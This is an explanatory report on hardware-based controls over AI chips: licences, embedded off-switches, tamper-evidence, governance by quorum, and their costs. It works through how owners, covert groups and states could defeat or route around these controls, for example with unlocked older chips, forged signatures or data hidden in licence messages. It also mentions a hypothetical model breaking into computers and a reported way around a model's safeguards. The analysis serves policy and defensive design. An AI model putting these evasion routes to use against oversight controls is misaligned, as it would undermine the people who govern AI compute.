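| Ordinary buyer avoiding fees or reporting rules | Look for flaws in the software | Run only genuine, signed firmware |
| Well-funded covert group | Also attack selected chips physically | Make an attack cost more than obeying the rules |
| State with a specialised laboratory | Alter individual chips, or compromise their design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

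Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly against the covert group, assumed to be a secret project with a billion dollars and expert hardware engineers. The switch is meant to stop the project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. That leaves $700 million, or $70,000 per chip, before the project pays for buildings and electricity. The project could therefore afford to spend twice the price of a chip on unlocking it.

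Petrie treats a state as the harder case because it may be involved in designing or making the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

### Why an owner is harder to resist than a hacker

Chip makers have mostly designed security features to protect a chip's user from other people, but with a chip licence, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user may be the attacker. A remote intruder can only send messages to a machine, and the staff running it may notice and disconnect it. An owner controls the building and the power supply, can work in private for years, and can ruin some chips while learning how to unlock the rest.

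Today's AI chips offer little protection against a determined owner or state. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100's security features are meant for clouds that several customers share, and don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Research on tamper resistance has concentrated on small, low-power devices such as smart cards, and engineers can't simply apply the same protection to AI chips, which run hot.

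Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips individually, and worries more about someone hiding a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would put it in every chip of a production run. To catch such flaws, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips.

Ansari also doubts that Petrie's security blocks can stay as small as 40,000 transistors once designers add defences against physical attack. But even at five times that size, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5% of an H100. The extra power use and design work may be a bigger obstacle than the space.

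Replacing chips frequently may help too. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, or that owners upgrade every two. If manufacturers fix each generation's flaws in the next, attackers have to find new ones. This doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to keep using the old chips.

### Leaving evidence instead of keeping everyone out

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to interfere with it. Attacking a tamper-resistant device is too expensive for some attackers but not all. A tamper-evident device may not prevent an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that one happened.

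Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard for states, because no lock is likely to withstand a national laboratory. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It can't physically stop a country from diverting uranium, but it makes secret diversion risky.

Suppose a state has 10,000 chips under a treaty and has secretly altered 1,000 of them. Inspectors choose 30 at random and can always recognise an altered chip. The chance that they miss all the altered chips is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. If the state has altered only 100, that chance rises to 74%, and the inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones, which suits rules about training runs that need thousands of chips.

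Once inspectors find the tampering, the authoriser can withhold licences, but the altered chips may no longer need them. Enforcement would then require putting pressure on the state by other means. Tamper-evidence also depends on the owner admitting inspectors, as IAEA members have agreed to do. Smugglers and thieves have made no such agreement, so the chip's lock has to withstand their tampering.

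### Six problems with trusting the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, lists six reasons to doubt the security features built into AI chips. Its proposed safeguards, some of them scattered through the appendices, roughly match the problems as follows:

| Problem | What lies behind it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' security features | Much tougher testing before anyone relies on a design |
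| Poor security practices | Chip makers rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products | Outside testing, open designs and a separate security module |
| Speed competes with security | Makers have more to gain from a faster chip or an earlier release | Separate devices to do the checking |
| Untrusted suppliers | One side may not trust the other's chip designers or factories | Disclosed designs, compared with a random sample of chips |
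| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the software | Tamper-evident cameras and more secure designs |
| Flaws that nobody can repair | An error in the circuits stays there after manufacture | Cancelled keys, other methods of checking, or new chips |

Baker and colleagues think that security features in current and next-generation chips are unlikely to be robust, though they acknowledge that some products have improved. For example, people used to break the iPhone's start-up protection regularly, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

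Separate checking devices avoid the conflict between speed and security, and technicians could add them to existing chips. But precise checks might need one device per chip, or millions in total. A device reading 100 gigabytes a second from a connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only samples or analyse the data as it passed.

Baker and colleagues would therefore also rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. Meta, for example, listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. A state that tampered with its chips would need engineers, who might also talk. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

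These safeguards could give two rival states fairly good evidence about each other if both agreed to be checked. Only the intelligence agencies could do much without the owner's cooperation.

### What is ready, and what is still theoretical

Ansari's survey of April 2026 sorts its 20 mechanisms by function: seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. It rates how close each is to use, and some have different ratings for different versions. The table gives the main examples:

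| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records; rough power monitoring; trade data | Inspections | Export controls; refusing cloud customers; duties to report large training runs |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks; chip registers; location checks by software | Attestation using existing commercial features | Limits on networks outside the chip |
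| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | FlexHEG; proof of how a developer trained a model | Off-switches; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Several parties jointly approving a training run with their keys | Limits on connections built into the chip |

None of the methods in the top row can stop a chip that an unwilling owner already has. Export controls apply before the sale, a cloud company can refuse service only to its own customers, and the other methods produce information or create legal duties. Ansari calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical".

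Ansari then asks which mechanisms would suit four situations. For regulation within one country, cloud records and identity checks already provide much of what is needed. Industry self-regulation can also use records and access controls, but few mechanisms that need new hardware or cooperation between rivals. An agreement between two states would also need location checks, attestation and control over chipmaking equipment. A treaty among many states would rely most on hardware mechanisms, including operation counts, proof of training and off-switches, which are among the least developed.

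The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further ahead. The ratings are still useful for judging legislation. Ansari advises governments to fund research on the immature mechanisms and not to pass laws that assume they exist.

### Going around the lock

The simplest way to avoid a lock is to use a chip made before the lock existed. Millions of these chips already exist. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sales have grown quickly since then, so replacing every unlocked chip would now cost much more.

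Petrie cites an Epoch AI finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If this growth continued and every new chip had a lock from a certain date, the older, unlocked chips would still work, but they would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40 months. At that rate, waiting four years to sell the first locked chip would multiply the unlocked computing power by about 28.

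An owner could also buy chips from a maker outside the scheme. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other major producers, so a few governments could in principle require locks on nearly all such chips. China is trying to end its dependence on these companies. The sources that Ansari reviews disagree about how close it is. One describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, while another describes Chinese chips as close to matching recent Western designs. In one economic model, very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own development.

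More efficient training reduces the number of chips an owner needs. If the computing required to reach a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> when the cap began. Regulators could lower the cap, but each reduction would affect more harmless work.

Someone who already has a model's weights needs even less computing. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 1% is 10<sup>24</sup>, which 1,000 chips could perform in under 12 days if each ran at a full speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A group with 1,000 old or foreign chips would not need to defeat a lock to fine-tune the model.

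Owners can also spread training across many sites. INTELLECT-1 was trained this way, with sites exchanging updates only once every 38 minutes. A full update of its 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, would be 20 gigabytes. Sending that in 38 minutes takes about nine megabytes a second, less than a hundredth of the one-gigabyte-a-second limit once proposed for traffic between groups of chips. It is less clear whether this method can keep up with the largest centralised training runs.

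Spreading the work across data centres makes it harder to detect and count, because each one runs only part of it. But if all the chips have locks, 10,000 chips in a hundred buildings still need as many licences as 10,000 chips in one. The method is most useful to someone who can collect small numbers of unlocked chips from many places.

*Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately assumes that decentralised training will work with little loss of efficiency and that training methods may improve rapidly. It still concludes that states could learn to verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years. Under these assumptions, the rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

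### How long would the controls take?

The published estimates start from different points and assume different amounts of effort:

| Control | Estimated time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check in firmware | Within a year, according to Petrie in 2024 | Existing chips have the necessary security features |
| Location checks by software | Near-term, according to Ansari | Several dozen trusted servers |
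| Verifiable rules for data centres | Within about five years, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* | Serious effort, including new checking hardware |
| FlexHEG with strong physical security | Several years, according to its designers | Early versions may be less secure |
| Embedded off-switch | Years to design and make, then longer to displace older chips, according to Petrie | Support from a leading chip designer |

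Ansari uses CNAS's estimate that on-chip controls in general would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began in earnest in December 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

That may be too late, because Ansari expects the advantage of having so few chip manufacturers to last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates rest on rough judgements about factories and training methods, so a difference of a year or two means little. But they leave little room for delay, and development can't really start until a chip maker agrees to take part.

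A firmware licence could be ready much sooner than locks built throughout a chip's circuits and would cover some chips already in use, but it is easier to attack. A government might reasonably use it as a stopgap against ordinary buyers while engineers develop something stronger. It would be a poor basis for a treaty between rival states.

### What if someone can forge the signature?

Someone who could forge the authoriser's signature on a chip licence would not need to tamper with the chip, and the same method might work on every chip that accepts the same public key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names forged licences as a key risk for this kind of scheme. In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in several cryptographic schemes, so the risk deserves more attention than it received when Petrie and others wrote their proposals.

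On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and no production system depended on it. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The result is easy to verify because anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of the scheme, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement, PostQuantum.com reported in September in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

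Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a shortened version of AES-128, a common encryption method. In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, an older scheme for signatures and encryption, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*.

The most important announcement for chip licences was also the least detailed. In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by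 the first half of 2027.

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on the mathematics of elliptic curves. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the joint statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a blunter warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which he said had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

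| Finding in 2026 | Does it touch a scheme in Petrie's off-switch? |
|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | No. Petrie wants some quantum-resistant blocks but doesn't name HAWK |
| Attack on shortened AES-128 | No. One type of block uses AES-256, a different version |
| Weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA | No. No block uses RSA |
| Weaknesses disclosed in December | Possibly ECDSA, but the companies have not said |

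Prince's advice is good evidence that designers should stop relying on ECDSA alone, but it doesn't show that anyone can forge an ECDSA signature. He may have been recommending a wide safety margin. Even if the weakness concerns elliptic curves, the public doesn't know how much computing an attack would take.

If the signature scheme in Petrie's hardwired blocks were broken, it would stay broken for the life of the chip, because it couldn't be changed with a software update as a website's can. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws the opposite lesson from December, that organisations should be able to change algorithms instead of relying on one.

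A licence check in firmware would be easier to change, but an owner who could forge licences would have no reason to install the update. If the chip used the same weak scheme to verify its firmware, the owner might also be able to replace the licence check. Attestation and location checks have a related weakness, because someone who could forge a chip's signature could send false reports in its name.

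Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of block on one chip would limit what an attacker gains by defeating one kind. Suppose a third of the blocks use ECDSA, a third use a quantum-resistant signature, and a third use stored secret bits that need no cryptography. Someone who learns to forge ECDSA signatures can unlock only the first third, and the chip still can't do useful work. The attacker would also need one method to get past the quantum-resistant blocks and another for the secret-bit blocks, which no advance in mathematics can open.

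One drawback of mixing schemes is that blocks using AES-256 or stored bits have to keep a secret on the chip, where an owner might try to extract it. Petrie would give each block a different secret, so that learning one wouldn't unlock the others. The paper estimates the size of the ECDSA and AES blocks but not of a quantum-resistant block, so it is unclear how many of those would fit.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI had become good at finding such weaknesses at the best possible time, while the world was still choosing replacements for its older schemes. The timing is also good for the embedded off-switch. Nobody has manufactured it yet, so its designers can still replace ECDSA without recalling any chips.

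## What do these controls cost those who comply with them?

An owner who never tries to break a chip lock still has to keep the chip supplied with licences. If a fault stops the licences, the chip halts even though its owner has followed the rules. Operators may also have to disclose details of their work they would rather keep private, and chip makers may lose customers who don't want hardware that somebody else can stop. Most of the mechanisms don't exist yet, so researchers have measured very few of these burdens.

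### How long should a licence last?

A chip with an embedded off-switch halts if it loses contact with the authoriser for long enough. Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices that someone carries to the data centre.

Suppose a licence lasts a week at full speed. If the owner renews it only on the last day, a network failure that morning could stop the chips by evening. If the owner tops it up to a full week every morning, each chip can always run for at least six days without a network connection. But anyone who takes over the data centre just after a renewal also gets a week of full-speed use, even if the authoriser finds out within the hour.

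The table compares three licence lengths for 10,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

| Licence length, topped up daily | Outage that every chip survives | Longest unauthorised use at full speed | Work the chips could do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 2 days | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| 7 days | 6 days | 7 days | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
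| 30 days | 29 days | 30 days | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

A week's work is about 6% of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the training threshold in California's failed shutdown bill, so a weekly licence gives up little control over the training of very large models. It gives up much more control over the use of stolen models, because a week may be long enough to do serious harm with one.

Losing power wipes the allowance in Petrie's embedded blocks, however long the licence, so a chip that restarts during a network outage can't work until a new licence arrives. A flood that cut off both electricity and internet access could leave the chips idle after the power came back. Petrie's earlier firmware design is less vulnerable because a chip can store unused licences. Petrie also suggests circuits that reset the allowance when they detect an attempt to disrupt the chip's voltage, and an ordinary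 electrical fault could presumably trigger them too.

### What if the authoriser loses its keys?

A broken connection is temporary, but losing the authoriser's private keys could disable the chips permanently, because nobody can replace the matching public keys wired into them. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the private keys, the chips would never work again. For a million chips at $30,000 each, that would be a loss of $30 billion.

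The proposed remedy is to keep several encrypted backups in different places, inside specially secured hardware and behind strict physical controls. Each backup is another copy that someone could steal, so Petrie would require several independent parties to act together and would use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't affect every batch.

Requiring several parties to sign can make renewals less reliable. Suppose five parties hold keys, each is available on 99% of days, and their problems are unrelated. If all five have to sign, renewals are possible on only about 95% of days (0.99<sup>5</sup>). If any three are enough, renewals fail on about one day in 100,000.

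### When hospitals and banks depend on the model

A shutdown order also affects people who had nothing to do with the incident. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to summarise patients' records, and the same model has been breaking into computers elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security consider a range of measures, which would affect the hospital very differently:

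- If the company disables only the model's ability to operate other software, the hospital may not notice.
- If the company slows the model down, staff wait longer for each summary.
- If the company moves its customers to an earlier version, the summaries continue but may contain more mistakes.
- If the company suspends the model, staff have to read the records themselves.

Some commercial products already allow fairly precise action. Axios reports that MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account. Chip licences are much less precise. RAND's scheme would slow a chip with an expired licence to 1% of its normal speed, so a summary that used to take two seconds would take more than three minutes.

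A broad shutdown can also disrupt a service without stopping the AI system behind it. An article in the trade publication A-Team Insight points out that financial firms design their systems to stay available when some equipment fails. If a UK data centre goes offline, its work may move to another region, and queued tasks may still run. A bank could end up with a slower service while the AI system that worried officials keeps running. The article recommends spreading emergency controls across infrastructure, identity, access, data and workflow.

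Organisations can prepare for disruption by arranging a substitute model. Gartner, a consultancy, considers disruptions to outside models highly probable and advises companies to design systems that don't depend on one supplier. A substitute helps if an order affects only one supplier's model. It helps less if the government stops several companies' systems at once, a power the campaign group ControlAI thinks it should have, or if both suppliers use chips that depend on the same licences.

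The last resort is for people to take over from the AI. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes real fallback from plans that exist only in slide decks and risk registers. With real fallback, staff know what should trigger a handover and who can shut the AI down. They have practised working without it, and managers have watched them do so safely. The post finds hints of a gap between planned and real fallback in healthcare and chemical manufacturing.

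In November, a worldwide failure of Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Copilot, unrelated to any shutdown order, forced traders to do business by phone and fax, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The traders still had phones and knew how to trade with them. A hospital whose staff had relied on AI summaries for years might find it harder to work without them. To be ready for a shutdown, it would also have to pay for spare staff and regular practice, even if no one ever ordered one. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to have a plan before a shutdown disrupts their daily work.

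### What operators have to reveal

Each kind of control gives an outside party some information about the operator:

| Mechanism | What an outside party could learn |
|---|---|
| Chip licence | Roughly how hard the chips are working, from how often they need renewal |
| Timed location check | How far the chip could be from a server, and whether it is online |
| Remote attestation | Which hardware and software the operator is using |
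| Power or activity readings | Whether the chips are training a model or running one |
| FlexHEG with an outside key authority | Which chips are working together |
| Agent identifier | Which services a person's agent uses, if one provider handles all the checks |

Some of the information these controls reveal is commercially sensitive. A competitor who learned that a company's use of licences had doubled might guess that the company was training a new model. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that some technology policy experts expected even a location requirement to raise major privacy concerns among customers and eventually lead to more intrusive controls.

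Companies don't necessarily object to tracking when they do it themselves. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security purposes, according to two sources cited by Reuters. Google keeps that information, whereas the Chip Security Act is meant to help the government locate other people's chips.

The objection is strongest in data centres that keep their machines off the internet. A chip with 1,000 of Petrie's blocks sends out 16 kilobytes of random numbers at each renewal, which is enough space for 500 encryption keys of 256 bits each. Well-encrypted data also looks random, so a guard who inspected the message couldn't tell whether a compromised chip had hidden a secret in it.

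Stealing a large model this way would be slow. If 10,000 chips each renewed twice a day, they would send out 320 megabytes daily, so sending out a 140-gigabyte model would take more than a year. Passwords and keys are a more realistic concern. Petrie lists preventing the blocks from secretly sending out data as a security goal, and would rely on the same audits meant to catch flaws added at the factory.

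Other designs send out less data. With firmware licences, the owner could report each chip's ID once and after that only bring licences in, unless the regulator also wanted proof that the old licences had been used up. If embedded blocks used an ID and a counter instead of random numbers, staff should be able to predict the outgoing message and check that it contains nothing else.

Designers can also limit what the authority learns. For example, confidential computing can hide a model's weights from the people testing it. However, FlexHEG's designers no longer expect early versions to report nothing. The imprecision of location checks is partly an advantage, because a customer may not mind revealing which country its chips are in but could have good reason to keep the address secret.

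### China's questions about the H20

The best-known trade dispute over these controls concerned Nvidia's H20 AI chip, which, according to Nvidia, had none of them. The United States restricted sales of the chip to China in April 2025 (TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*) and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Fortune, 2025).

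China's cyberspace regulator said that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely, and that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips (Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

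The lawmakers' proposals don't show that the H20 had the features they wanted in future chips. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, and it wouldn't have required a kill switch. Even so, it gave the Chinese regulator a reason to question an American product. The regulator may have had other motives, since China wants to depend less on foreign chips. The sales Nvidia lost because of the dispute are also hard to estimate, because the US restrictions had already interrupted H20 sales that year.

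Nvidia published its statement against kill switches and backdoors in August 2025, within days of the summons. It repeated its position when it launched its location service, assuring customers that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" (PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*).

By December 2026, Nvidia had changed its approach to location but apparently not to kill switches. It now requires some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which was optional at launch. At a Senate hearing on December 3, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was working to strengthen its safeguards against smuggling (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But Nvidia has not publicly endorsed a way to disable chips after sale, and its Sentry product acts only on AI agents.

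Even some supporters of chip tracking avoid any association with kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* agrees with Nvidia that chips shouldn't have them. It also says the bill forbids them, although the bill merely does not require them.

### Is every lock a backdoor?

In Nvidia's August 2025 statement, Reber argues that any built-in way to disable a chip is a vulnerability, whatever its purpose, because hackers could try to take control of it and a flaw in the hardware would be permanent. Reber favours several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut down a system. The statement compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Reber regards remotely wiping a lost phone as different because it is optional and the phone's owner controls it.

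Reber's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Reber adds that the existence of government access was enough to damage users' confidence.

Unlike a secret backdoor, a lock like Petrie's would be known to buyers, and outside experts could audit it. The main design stores no secret on the chip and gives the authoriser no access to the owner's data. It also has no "off" signal, so someone who stole the private key could unlock chips but couldn't turn them off. To turn chips off, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block renewals until the licences ran out.

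This is a good answer to the claim that a lock would let hackers switch off chips at will. It is less convincing for FlexHEG, because someone could misuse its update channel. With either design, a fault in the lock itself could still stop an honest owner's work.

Being open about a chip lock may not reassure foreign customers. The US government announced the Clipper Chip publicly, and people still distrusted it. An audit could confirm that a lock has no hidden functions, but the chip would still stop when the authoriser withheld permission. The audit would therefore not reassure a buyer who fears that the authoriser will deliberately abuse that power.

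Chatham House argues that unpredictable US policy already gives friendly countries reason to be wary of relying on AI systems they don't control. Washington scrapped its main rule on AI chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress tried to tighten them. Chatham House sees the growth of "sovereign AI" projects, in which countries develop their own systems, as a response to this uncertainty. Because the argument is about export policy, it is only indirect evidence of how chip locks would affect sales. But a lock would also affect the chips a customer already has, whereas export rules mostly affect its next purchase.

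### Which costs has anyone measured?

Companies that sell or build on advanced models would have to pay for shutdown controls too. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava calls these controls "costly and burdensome" to build, but gives no figures. The models' developers would have to do most of the work, because their customers usually can't access the models' internals. Some customers are already asking for contracts that would let them stop a supplier's AI, so developers may have to bear some of this cost even if the Act never passes.

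The table separates measurements from estimates and assertions.

| Cost | Size | Evidence | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each job at a hardware gate | About 2 milliseconds per pass through a model | El-Hadedy's measurement on one prototype | Operator |
| Collecting a chip's own activity readings | No measurable slowdown | Rahman and Tajdari's measurement | Operator |
| Taking two Anthropic models offline | 18 days without them | The June 2026 shutdown | Anthropic and its customers |
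| Adding 10,000 security blocks to a chip | 0.5% of its area | Petrie's estimate | Chip maker |
| Protecting the direct links between chips | Work equal to 3% of a chip's capacity | Petrie and Aarne's estimate | Chip maker or buyer |
| Administering the Chip Security Act | $12 million through 2031 | Congressional Budget Office estimate | US taxpayers |
| Building shutdown controls into models | No figure | Bhargava's assertion | Developer |
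| Lost trust in American chips | No figure | Reber's assertion | Chip maker |

The measurements are encouraging, but they cover only small parts of a working system. None shows how often a licensing service would fail or how much a failure would harm the people who depend on it.

A rough calculation suggests that interruptions could cost more than the extra circuits. If a chip's price rose in proportion to its area, Petrie's blocks would add $150 to a $30,000 chip, or $1.5 million for 10,000 chips. If those chips last three years, together they lose about $274,000 in value a day, whether or not they are working. Five and a half idle days would cost as much as the blocks, before counting lost business. The owner would bear that loss even if the authoriser caused the interruption, unless a contract or law shifted it to someone else.

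## Who should hold the power to permit or stop AI systems?

Without a chip lock, nobody can stop an AI system running in its operator's own building unless the operator agrees. The lock removes that veto and gives one to the authoriser, whose agreement the operator needs to keep the system running. Chandra and colleagues say that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority. They treat the choice of key holder, whether a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives, as a basic assumption about trust.

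The body that authorises AI systems may also operate them. Suppose a government requires a licence for every AI chip in the country and signs the licences itself. It can stop a company, a university or a thief from using the chips by withholding licences. But if its own intelligence agency trains a model in breach of the rules, the government can sign licences for that too. Control applies to every operator only if it also binds the government or company that holds the signing keys.

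Technical research often leaves this problem to others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements. It divides an agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms, but assesses only whether the mechanisms are technically feasible. It sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

### Four possible authorisers

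The authoriser could be the chip maker, one government, a domestic body that answers to the courts, or a group of states. The table's times are rough estimates of how long a decision to stop a system would take, not counting any time left on a chip's licence.

| Authoriser | Who could abuse the power | Who could block a shutdown | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its managers, or a government that can give them orders | Managers who don't want to lose a customer | Hours |
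| One government | Officials and political leaders | The same officials and leaders | Hours |
| Domestic body under court review | The body, until a court intervenes | The body, or a judge who suspends its decision | Hours to weeks, depending on whether it must hear the operator first |
| Group of states | Enough states acting together | Any states whose signatures can keep the chips running | Days or longer, unless they have agreed a procedure in advance |

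A chip maker knows its own products, but because it also sells them, it might overlook a violation by a large customer or make renewals difficult for a customer that competes with it. It would also have to obey its own government. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June order despite disagreeing with it, and an American chip maker would probably obey an order to stop signing licences. Giving such a company the keys would therefore give the US government much of the power.

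Court review offers some protection against a government that misuses its power. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. A foreign buyer might not find this very reassuring, because the court belongs to the same country as the authority it reviews.

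The European Union already has a regulator with standing powers over AI models, the AI Office. Goryachev notes that since August 2026 it has been able to request measures that include withdrawing a general-purpose model from the EU market. Withdrawal controls who may offer the model in Europe, but it wouldn't halt a private copy running on someone's own chips.

### Three signatures out of five

A quorum rule divides the power to sign licences among several key holders. Suppose chips accept a licence only if at least three of five key holders have signed it. A criminal who bribes two of them, or steals their keys, can't obtain a licence. But if three holders are absent or refuse to sign, the other two can't produce a licence, and the chips halt when their current licences run out.

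In general, if there are *n* holders and a licence needs *k* signatures, then

holders needed to permit = *k*

holders needed to stop = *n* − *k* + 1

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, which is six in this example. So if one more signature is required, wrongful permission takes one more holder and wrongful shutdown takes one fewer.

Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of coming under the control of someone who wants to misuse the keys. The table shows the chance that this person controls enough holders to issue licences, or to stop the chips by withholding licences.

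| Signatures required, out of five | Enough captured holders to issue licences | Enough captured holders to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three out of five signatures is the balanced choice, but it may not suit everyone. A regulator that mainly fears a secret training run would want to require more signatures, while a hospital that mainly fears losing its computers would want fewer.

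These figures also depend on the holders being independent. If all five work in the same country, its government may be able to give orders to all of them, and the quorum would not restrain that government. Petrie proposed a quorum mainly to protect against key theft, and five offices in one country could be enough for that.

### Shutting down a chip by doing nothing

An official who orders a shutdown makes a decision that the company can ask a court to review. If licences expire automatically, the authoriser can shut a company down by not replying to its renewal request. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a licence for general use is effectively a remote off-switch.

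Suppose a company's chips have a week left on their licences when the regulator stops answering its requests. The company may not know whether it is under investigation or stuck in a backlog, so it asks a court to order the regulator to renew them. When the licences expire, the chips halt. If the case takes three weeks, the chips stand idle for two of them, even if the company wins. If the chips ran by default, they could keep working until the court ruled, unless the law made a shutdown order take effect immediately, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

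The quorum can reduce this danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the main FlexHEG study, discusses letting a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running. With five states, all five would have to refuse before the chip stopped. This protects well against abuse by one government but works poorly for emergency shutdowns, because a dangerous project could continue with the support of a single friendly state.

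They also consider the opposite arrangement, in which any major state could halt AI development. To limit the damage from a halt, chips used for research could run only with everyone's consent, while chips that run existing services would fall back on a basic set of permitted work. The hospital could then keep using its model while governments argued about training a new one. This would work only if people were prevented from using the service chips for research, and Aarne and Petrie expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

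### The June order and the case for emergency powers

The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June raised all three questions that Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier ask about kill switches: who uses them, what they shut off, and when that is justified.

The Commerce Department made the decision. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which can impose an export-licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but export controls had never been enforced against access to an AI model. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order raised legal questions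 about whether the United States can decide who may use an AI system.

The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and in practice it cut off everyone. Whether it was justified depends on facts that the two sides dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a serious way around one model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared.

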